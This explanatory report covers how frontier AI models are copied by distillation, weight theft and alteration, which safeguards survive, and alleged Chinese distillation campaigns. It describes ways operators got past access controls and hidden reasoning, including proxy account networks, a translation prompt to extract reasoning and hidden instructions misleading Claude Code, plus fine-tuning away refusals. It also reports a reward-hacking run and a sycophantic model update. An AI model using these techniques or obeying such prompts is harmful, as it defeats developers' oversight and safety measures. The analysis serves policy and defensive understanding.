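# Copying of frontier AI models by distillation and theft, and whether the copies keep their safeguards

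## What counts as a copy of a frontier model, and what are its safeguards?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building each one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to a model but keep the model itself private. An outsider who wants the same abilities without paying as much has two main options. One is distillation, which means training another model on the frontier model's answers. The other is to break in and steal the model. Governments now treat both as questions of national security. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models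 since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

The complaint is partly commercial and partly about safety. Developers train their models to decline requests for help with, say, a biological weapon, and they add filters and monitoring. A copy might have none of these safeguards, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled copies probably lack them. Whether that is right depends first on the kind of copy.

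### Weights, APIs and open-weight release

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Nearly everything the trained model can do is encoded in its weights.

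RAND, an American research organization, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model's weights fill a file terabytes in size. Someone who has the file needs only computer chips and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, to run it. RAND thinks it might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The study cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and less than half a cent for running a model for a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those figures are old, but a weight file is worth taking because running a model costs so much less than training one.

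Most customers never have access to the weights. They use an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends a prompt over the internet, and the developer runs the model on its own machines and sends back an answer. A chatbot app works in much the same way but has an interface that is easier to use. In both cases, the customer is using a system that contains a model. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, which means further training the finished model on the customer's own examples. The altered weights stay on the developer's servers.

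Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for these models than "open source", which people often use, because the training data and code usually stay private. Anyone who downloads the model can run it on their own hardware without sending sensitive data to another company, and can fine-tune it for legal drafting or a language that the original handles badly.

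A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper came out.

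### Three things that people call a copy

Words like "stolen" and "pirated" are used for very different events. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum about Chinese distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) used "steal" in its headline, and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. But distillation doesn't require breaking into a network. It can be done through an account that can send prompts, even one obtained by lying. The same week, a House committee advanced a bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the bill's target as "model extraction attacks", however, which Uren (2026),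 in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, gives as another name for distillation attacks.

Theft in the ordinary sense would be an outside hacker or an employee copying the file that contains the model's weights. The copy has the same weights as the original, so it has the same knowledge, behavior and weaknesses. The only difference is who controls the machine it runs on.

A distilled model is a separate model trained to imitate another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from a safety body set up by frontier developers, describes a "student" model that gains a "teacher" model's abilities by training on its outputs. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and architecture, and its developer will normally have trained it on a great deal of other material too. *Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026), a paper on tracing stolen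 model components, notes that a student can match its teacher's outputs and still be "a separate model".

Distillation can be legitimate. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech models, and that developers now commonly use the method to produce synthetic training data. Anthropic acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Academics also distill commercial models, and Toner testified that the field largely accepts this so long as they aren't building a competitor. The Forum considers distillation authorized if it happens inside one company or under a license that allows it, and unauthorized if it violates the teacher's terms of use. Companies and agencies also call unauthorized distillation "adversarial distillation"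 or a "distillation attack". An authorized distiller may see more of the teacher's output, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, while an outsider usually sees only the finished text. But permission itself does not affect the student's weights, so two students with identical training would be identical models even if only one was authorized.

The remaining case is a published model that someone has altered. Taking the model is lawful, or at least the developer invited it, and the concern is the alteration. Most alterations are harmless, but some are meant to make the model answer requests it used to refuse. The change can be small compared with the original. *Who Trained This Adapter?* describes adapters, which are compact sets of extra weights that users attach to a public model or merge into it, and can share without the rest of the model.

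The distinction already shapes policy. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation in the same week. That position depends on treating the three cases separately.

Developers also worry about losing research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, which are found in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival who learned such a technique could use it to train a better model. That would be a real loss, but no model would have been copied, so the question of whether a copy keeps its safeguards doesn't arise.

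### Where the safeguards sit

Developers apply safeguards to a model at several points, from choosing its training data to delivering an answer to a customer. They use several because each one fails some of the time. When a model is copied, it matters whether a safeguard is in the weights or outside them.

The earliest safeguard a developer can add is to remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tried this with dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions that stand in for bioweapons knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. This safeguard is in the weights themselves, which lack the dangerous knowledge, whereas other methods make the model unwilling to share it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering suits whole fields of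 science better than behavior such as rudeness or the refusal of harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The results also depend on how well the filtering is done, and they cite one attempt, on gpt-oss, that was ineffective.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more answers like those rated highly, such as a polite refusal to help build a bomb. Developers then collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway, and train the model against those too. Because all this training changes the weights, anyone who copies the weights also copies its effects. But it does not reliably remove the underlying knowledge, and clever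 prompting can still bring that out, even in the original model. Bengio and colleagues mention one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

System-level safeguards are separate programs that the developer runs around the model. One filter may read the prompt before the model does, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring software scans across an account's conversations for signs of misuse, including harmful projects split into innocent-looking questions, and the developer can ban the account. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model. A thief who copies only the weights doesn't need to disable them, because they aren't part of the weights.

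Finally, a developer that keeps its weights private can decide who gets an account. It can check customers' identities and refuse customers from whole countries. Anthropic, for example, does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes its weights permanently loses this control, as well as the ability to improve the safeguards later or withdraw the model.

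### What each kind of copy keeps

The table below shows which safeguards a copy has when it is first made. Its entries follow from the definitions alone. Later sections cover the evidence on how real copies behave.

| Safeguard | Copied weight file | Distilled student | Altered open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | Keeps the gap | Has only the gaps in its own training data | Keeps the gap, unless the alteration fills it |
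| Refusal training | Keeps all of it | Has what its own developer trains in, and whatever the teacher's answers happen to carry | Keeps what the alteration leaves |
| System-level safeguards | Loses all of them | Has none of the teacher's; its developer may run its own | Had none that bind a downloader; a company hosting it may add some |
| Control over accounts | Loses it | Escapes the teacher's; its developer decides who gets access | Had none, since anyone could download it |

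Straight after the theft, a stolen model would still refuse to explain nerve agents. But the thief can fine-tune it the same afternoon to remove those refusals, and it then belongs in the right-hand column, as an altered model that nobody published. Theft may be worse than open publication, because the developer of a closed model may have relied on filters that don't come with the weights. A developer that plans to publish weights knows it will lose those filters, and can prepare by cleaning the training data or testing what the model does after hostile fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that stolen weights would carry the risks of open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

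A student model never had its teacher's safeguards, so what matters is whether its own developer added any. The usual vocabulary of "stripping" fits open-weight models, whose safeguards people do remove, but is misleading for students. Kratsios's memorandum, as the Washington Examiner quotes it, uses this vocabulary when it accuses distillers of acting to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". A distiller could come close to what the memorandum describes by removing every refusal from the collected answers before training, but one who asked only about programming would have few refusals to remove.

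Even so, a teacher's answers may pass on its dispositions, good or bad, along with its skills, without anyone intending it. *Imprinting* (2026) trained two teachers from the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one to accept harm to people in the pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. It then gave their students a management dilemma that had not been part of the students' training. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose to risk hurting someone, and the other student chose the safer option. Gaps in a teacher's information are harder to pass on. If the teacher lacks information about a certain toxin, its answers will not teach the student about it, but the student's developer may have trained the student on a textbook that covers it.

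Publishing an open-weight model removes its outer layers of safeguards, so they are already gone when someone alters it. A company that hosts the altered model can add its own filters, but those protect only that company's service. The alteration can still change the weights, and it may do so in ways that the person making it did not intend. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes also weakened a model's refusals.

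One model can pass through more than one column. Suppose a company distills a frontier model through an API, adds some refusal training and publishes the student's weights. Someone else then downloads the weights and trains the refusals out. This last step removes the safeguards that the company added, since the frontier developer's filters stopped mattering once the company had finished collecting answers.

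## How does distillation through an API work?

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. API customers usually can't see these, so they have to train the student on the text the teacher produces. In 2023, students trained this way mostly learned the teacher's style. Results got much better once models began writing out their reasoning. Distillers now also collect several other kinds of output.

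### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token according to those probabilities. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in a real text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, instead trained a small model to match a large model's probabilities. Their method works for words as well as for images and speech.

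The probabilities contain information that the right answer alone leaves out. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photo of a BMW. A good image model assigns a very low probability to "garbage truck", but a far lower one to "carrot". A student model trained only on the label "BMW" learns nothing about which mistakes are reasonable.

The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

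D = Σ p(w) × ln[p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to a word w, q(w) is the student's probability for the same word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two agree everywhere. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "jug" 0.7, "coffee" 0.2 and "sink" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The three terms are then:

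- jug: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.392
- coffee: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.139
- sink: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069

They add up to about 0.18 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and the student's, so the score for "jug" goes up by 0.3 units, while "coffee" goes down by 0.2 and "sink" by 0.1.

Hinton and colleagues minimized a closely related loss, the cross-entropy, −Σ p(w) × ln q(w), which is 0.99 in this example. It equals the divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher (0.80 here), so training the student to reduce one reduces the other by the same amount.

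They also softened the probabilities by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Without this softening, the unlikely answers would have almost no effect on the student when the teacher is nearly certain.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. After its score for "3" was raised by a fixed amount, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, which indicated which of them looked a bit like a 3.

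### What an API reveals

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a full set of probabilities would be about 100,000 numbers for each token of the answer. Commercial APIs don't return all of these, but some have offered the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

Even that limited access can expose some of the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer converts the model's internal state into scores for the tokens. With OpenAI's permission, they also tried two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, but recovered only the layer's width. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000.

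This was the first attack to extract precise information about a deployed language model's weights through its API, but it recovered only one layer. In Llama 65B, an open-weight model that Carlini and colleagues used as a check, that layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. They saw "no obvious methodology" for extracting the other layers and didn't expect to steal an entire model this way. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after hearing about the attack. Copying a model's abilities through an API requires training a student model to reproduce them.

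### Training on written answers

The distiller sends a large set of prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. The distiller then fine-tunes another model, the student, which is often an open-weight one, to predict each token of the saved answers from the tokens before it. The student trains on the word the teacher chose instead of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher wrote "jug" and the student gave that word a probability of 0.4, the student's loss at that point is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the teacher wrote "sink" and the student gave it 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61.

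Over thousands of completions of the same sentence, the average loss would be 0.99, exactly the cross-entropy from before. So the student learns the same thing on average from written answers as from the full probabilities. But most passages in a long answer occur only once, so the student sees only one draw from each. When that draw is "jug", training pushes "coffee" down twice as hard as it would with the full probabilities, even though the teacher would have written "coffee" a fifth of the time. These errors cancel out only over a lot of text. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly lists the number of outputs a distiller can get and the computing power available for training as limits on what the student can do.

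Text has the practical advantage that any language model can train on text from any other, even if the two models divide words into different tokens. That difference makes it awkward to compare their probabilities.

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training their own imitators. These had 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights and were trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. At first the imitators seemed to do very well. Paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

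The imitators did less well on tests with known answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. The model had only learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator also used one 81% of the time, about as often as ChatGPT did when it answered again (83%). One imitator gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine learning algorithm in the same confident layout as ChatGPT.

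Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 20 to 27. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its initial training on an enormous amount of text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Broadly matching ChatGPT would take a far larger and more varied collection of answers, or a better starting model. They acknowledged that cleverer ways of collecting data, or using ChatGPT to guide further training, might change the result.

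### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace gives the student much more to learn from than an answer alone. DeepSeek's R1 shows its traces, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, includes one for a competition problem whose answer is 12. In the trace, R1 treats the problem as a path made of line segments, then tries calculus, and eventually reduces the problem to finding a whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. It factors 289, gets n = 12, and checks the result. A student trained only on the answer would see just the number 12, while the trace also shows which methods to try, when to drop one and how to catch a mistake.

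DeepSeek used traces like this to distill R1 into six smaller models. This was authorized, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and the students were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 examples, going through the data two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, although R1 itself had needed a lot of it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

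The table shows how often each model's answer was correct. AIME is an American high school math competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The student sizes are in billions of weights.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student (70) | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
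| Qwen student (32) | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student (14) | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama student (8) | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen student (7) | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student (1.5) | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning and no teacher (32) | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Today's models score much higher, but the comparisons are still informative. The most useful one compares the two Qwen models with 32 billion weights. DeepSeek trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on examples from R1. The model trained on R1's examples scored 26 points higher in math and 17 points higher in programming. The examples were also cheap to create. DeepSeek estimated that, at rental prices, creating its fine-tuning data cost $10,000, while the main training runs for R1 and its predecessor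 R1-Zero cost $284,000. These figures exclude the cost of the models DeepSeek started from, including the Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had already paid to train.

None of the students matched R1, though DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the math competition but well below it on the science test, where guessing would score about 25%. This fits the 2023 finding that fine-tuning adds little knowledge, though a model that small would probably struggle with many things however it was trained.

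The results from R1's students don't contradict the findings of Gudibande and colleagues. DeepSeek reported results in math, science and programming, which its examples covered heavily, so the experiment resembles their narrow imitation more than their broad kind. The Qwen and Llama models were also much stronger than those available in early 2023. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, for a total of some 4.3 billion, nearly 30 times the largest imitation set of 2023. DeepSeek didn't test how much of the gain came from the traces and how much from better students and more data. It also had full access to the teacher's reasoning, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't get.

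### Marks, practice tasks and agent records

A teacher can also help a student that is learning by reinforcement. For many math and programming problems, though, the developer doesn't need a teacher to score the student's attempts, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. During R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected 16 attempts at each question and reinforced those that scored above the average of the 16.

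No such check exists for an essay or advice, so developers use another model, called a reward model, to judge the attempts. To build one, DeepSeek had its V3 model compare pairs of answers to the same question, four times per pair with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept the pairs where one answer was clearly better and trained the reward model on 66,000 such pairs. A distiller can get these judgments from someone else's model. Anthropic reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude "function as a reward model".

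Grading a student model's answers gives it feedback on the mistakes it actually makes, while saved answers show it only how the teacher would have responded. But the student can also learn to get higher grades without giving better answers. In one of DeepSeek's training runs, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

The teacher can also supply the tasks. Anthropic says some distillers want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A task might be a program with a bug in it and a test that passes once someone fixes the bug. The student can practice on it as often as its developer likes without querying the teacher again, and its solution needn't resemble the teacher's. Gudibande and colleagues thought the teacher's ability roughly capped what an imitator could achieve. That cap doesn't obviously apply to a student that learns by solving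 problems itself.

Distillers also collect records of agents at work. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, editing code, running it and trying again after an error message. With many APIs, the customer's own computer carries out these actions and sends back the results. The customer therefore has a full record of what the model did at each step and what happened next, and can train a student on it as on any other text. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, concentrated on tool use and on agents that write code, and that Moonshot also targeted agents that operate a computer.

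A single distillation request can look like one from an honest customer. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt has instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Anthropic found it suspicious that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of this prompt.

### Hidden reasoning

Because reasoning traces are such good training material, the big American developers no longer show them in full. Customers typically get the final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) uses the term "protected reasoning" for the record a model produces while working through a task.

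A distiller can ask a model to write a substitute for its original reasoning trace. Anthropic describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a new explanation, which may differ from what the model did the first time. For instance, it may leave out failed attempts, which are part of what makes a trace valuable.

The original traces have not always been secure either. In October 2026, Xint, a company that uses AI to find security flaws, reported a flaw in OpenAI's API that let its researchers recover raw reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Xint discovered the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it three days before Xint published its report, and paid a $6,000 bounty. Other researchers had reported a related weakness in August that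 affected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but OpenAI's first repairs didn't cover the flaw Xint found. Xint argued that someone could have used the flaw to distill OpenAI's models on a large scale. It didn't report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its work doesn't show how much a student model would have gained.

OpenAI tested whether student models learn more from exact reasoning traces than from high-level summaries, and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). According to O'Shei's summary of the experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security work, some with exact traces and others with summaries. The students with exact traces did better after fine-tuning and a light round of reinforcement learning. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues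 (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that once students go through reinforcement learning, data that anyone can easily get from current APIs improves their reasoning as much as the full hidden traces do.

Both results could be right. Exact traces may matter most to a distiller who plans little further training, and a well-funded lab that runs its own reinforcement learning may manage without them.

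## What have Chinese labs been accused of, and on what evidence?

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. It told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it didn't publish that evidence. Since then the accusations have grown more detailed and spread to more companies. Outsiders still can't inspect most of the evidence, which is in the American developers' private records.

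### The accusations so far

OpenAI raised the subject again in February 2026 in a memo to Congress. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was targeting it and other leading American companies to replicate their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to Just Security. It also said the employees had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions by sending requests through third-party routers that hid their origin. The same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

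Anthropic published much larger numbers on February 23. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek had the smallest share. Some of its requests were for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

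The White House took up the complaint in April with Kratsios's memorandum. Axios reported that one of its concerns was that distillation could remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This is a broader idea of a safeguard than refusing to help with weapons.

On June 10 Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, accusing Alibaba, a far bigger company than the three it had named before, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The operators mostly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

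Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. On September 8, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. This last claim is about how much the copying helped, so it needs different evidence from the claim that copying took place.

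Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. This time it accused seven Chinese labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Сизов (2026) reported a total of almost 200 million exchanges across five campaigns in the Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*.

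These are Anthropic's main figures:

| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
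| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

### How the labs got access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a lab there needs someone else's account. It can use one through a transfer station, a proxy service that resells access to American models. The lab's program sends a prompt to the station, which forwards it through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. The American developer sees the station's account but not the lab.

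A large transfer station needs many accounts because they keep getting banned. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 at once, some on Anthropic's API and some on cloud platforms that also offer Claude. The network replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and it mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to spot. Many people in China use transfer stations just to chat or write code, so the existence of a station doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an American think tank report, makes this point even though it is sympathetic to the accusations.

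Some of the other routes are ordinary services used in ways their owners didn't intend. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the labs went through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface and automatically obscure information about the user. If a developer blocked one route, the labs' software switched to another. The labs also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. API customers pay for every token, but subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so a subscription that a team uses around the clock can yield answers much more cheaply.

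The operators often opened fraudulent accounts through programs for students, security researchers and startups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of a Hacker News article, reports that they also used stolen credit cards and stolen API keys.

Anthropic's September report alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had routed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used Claude's responses as training data. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that the companies passed off the answers as their own and exposed sensitive military and government data. Real customers' prompts are useful to a distiller because they cover what customers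 want better than invented questions would, and they look like normal use.

A lab can also avoid contacting the American developer at all. ClawBeat mentions buying user transcripts from resellers, who can save and sell every prompt and answer that passes through their machines. The researchers who built imitators of ChatGPT in 2023 similarly relied on conversations that users had posted online. Banning accounts doesn't prevent the use of conversations that someone has already saved. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route "elusive" compared with direct attacks.

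Even with an account, the labs could normally see only summaries of Claude's reasoning. Sizov describes an attempt to get around this by presenting the request as a translation job. The prompt told Claude that it was an experienced translator and asked it to put its previous working memory into Japanese, written only in katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. The agencies say that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

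### How the accusers traced the requests

Although transfer stations can hide their customers, Anthropic says it identified them using IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), request metadata, and signs that accounts shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic claims "high confidence" in each of its February attributions.

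Accounts that Anthropic linked to DeepSeek sent requests in synchronized patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. Metadata from the accounts it linked to Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is decent evidence of who sent the requests but weaker evidence of why, because an employee of an AI lab might use Claude to fix ordinary bugs. The agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal programming tasks as well as for distillation.

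The case against MiniMax is the most convincing. Anthropic discovered the company's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A shift on that scale fits much better with an organized effort to collect answers than with ordinary use, though an engineer who only wants help with coding might also switch to a better model.

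Anthropic's February post described its evidence but did not include the logs, account records or samples of collected answers that outsiders would need to repeat the attribution. Anthropic had said it was publishing the findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake". It has good reasons to keep this material private, since logs contain customers' conversations and would help distillers avoid detection. Without it, though, readers have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses. Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on chips, and by June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

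OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported distillation, which makes the accusations somewhat more credible, since it is unlikely that all three are wrong. The September advisory adds less independent support than it might seem to, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on the same records. The advisory's entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot also list models and skills without the data that connect them to the companies.

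A little evidence is public. Reuters examined more than 80 academic papers and patent applications by Chinese researchers and found that several institutions linked to the military had collected outputs from American models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). These documents support the general claim that Chinese researchers train on American outputs, but the finding concerns military-linked institutions and doesn't show what DeepSeek or Alibaba did.

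China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged routing of user data to Claude, according to people who spoke to The Information for *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but the regulator evidently considers the allegation plausible enough to look into. It may also be better placed than American companies to check, because it can demand records they can't see.

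### What the counts measure

SCSP treats Anthropic's numbers as unverified allegations and notes that they are lower bounds. Even if the numbers are accurate, they count requests and answers, which is weak evidence of how much useful training data a lab obtained.

Anthropic's February post gives no token counts, which makes the labs' exchange counts hard to compare. An exchange could be a one-word grade on another model's answer or several pages of code. An agent that reads ten files and runs a set of tests five times may need more than 15 exchanges for a single task, because each step sends a new request to the model. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, so its 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer tasks. DeepSeek had only 150,000 exchanges, but they would be worth more per exchange if many of them produced long reasoning.

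The counts also leave out anything Anthropic didn't notice, such as purchased transcripts and requests it mistook for normal use. But they may include exchanges that the lab threw away or never meant to train on. The counts could therefore understate the lab's access to the model and overstate how much data it trained on.

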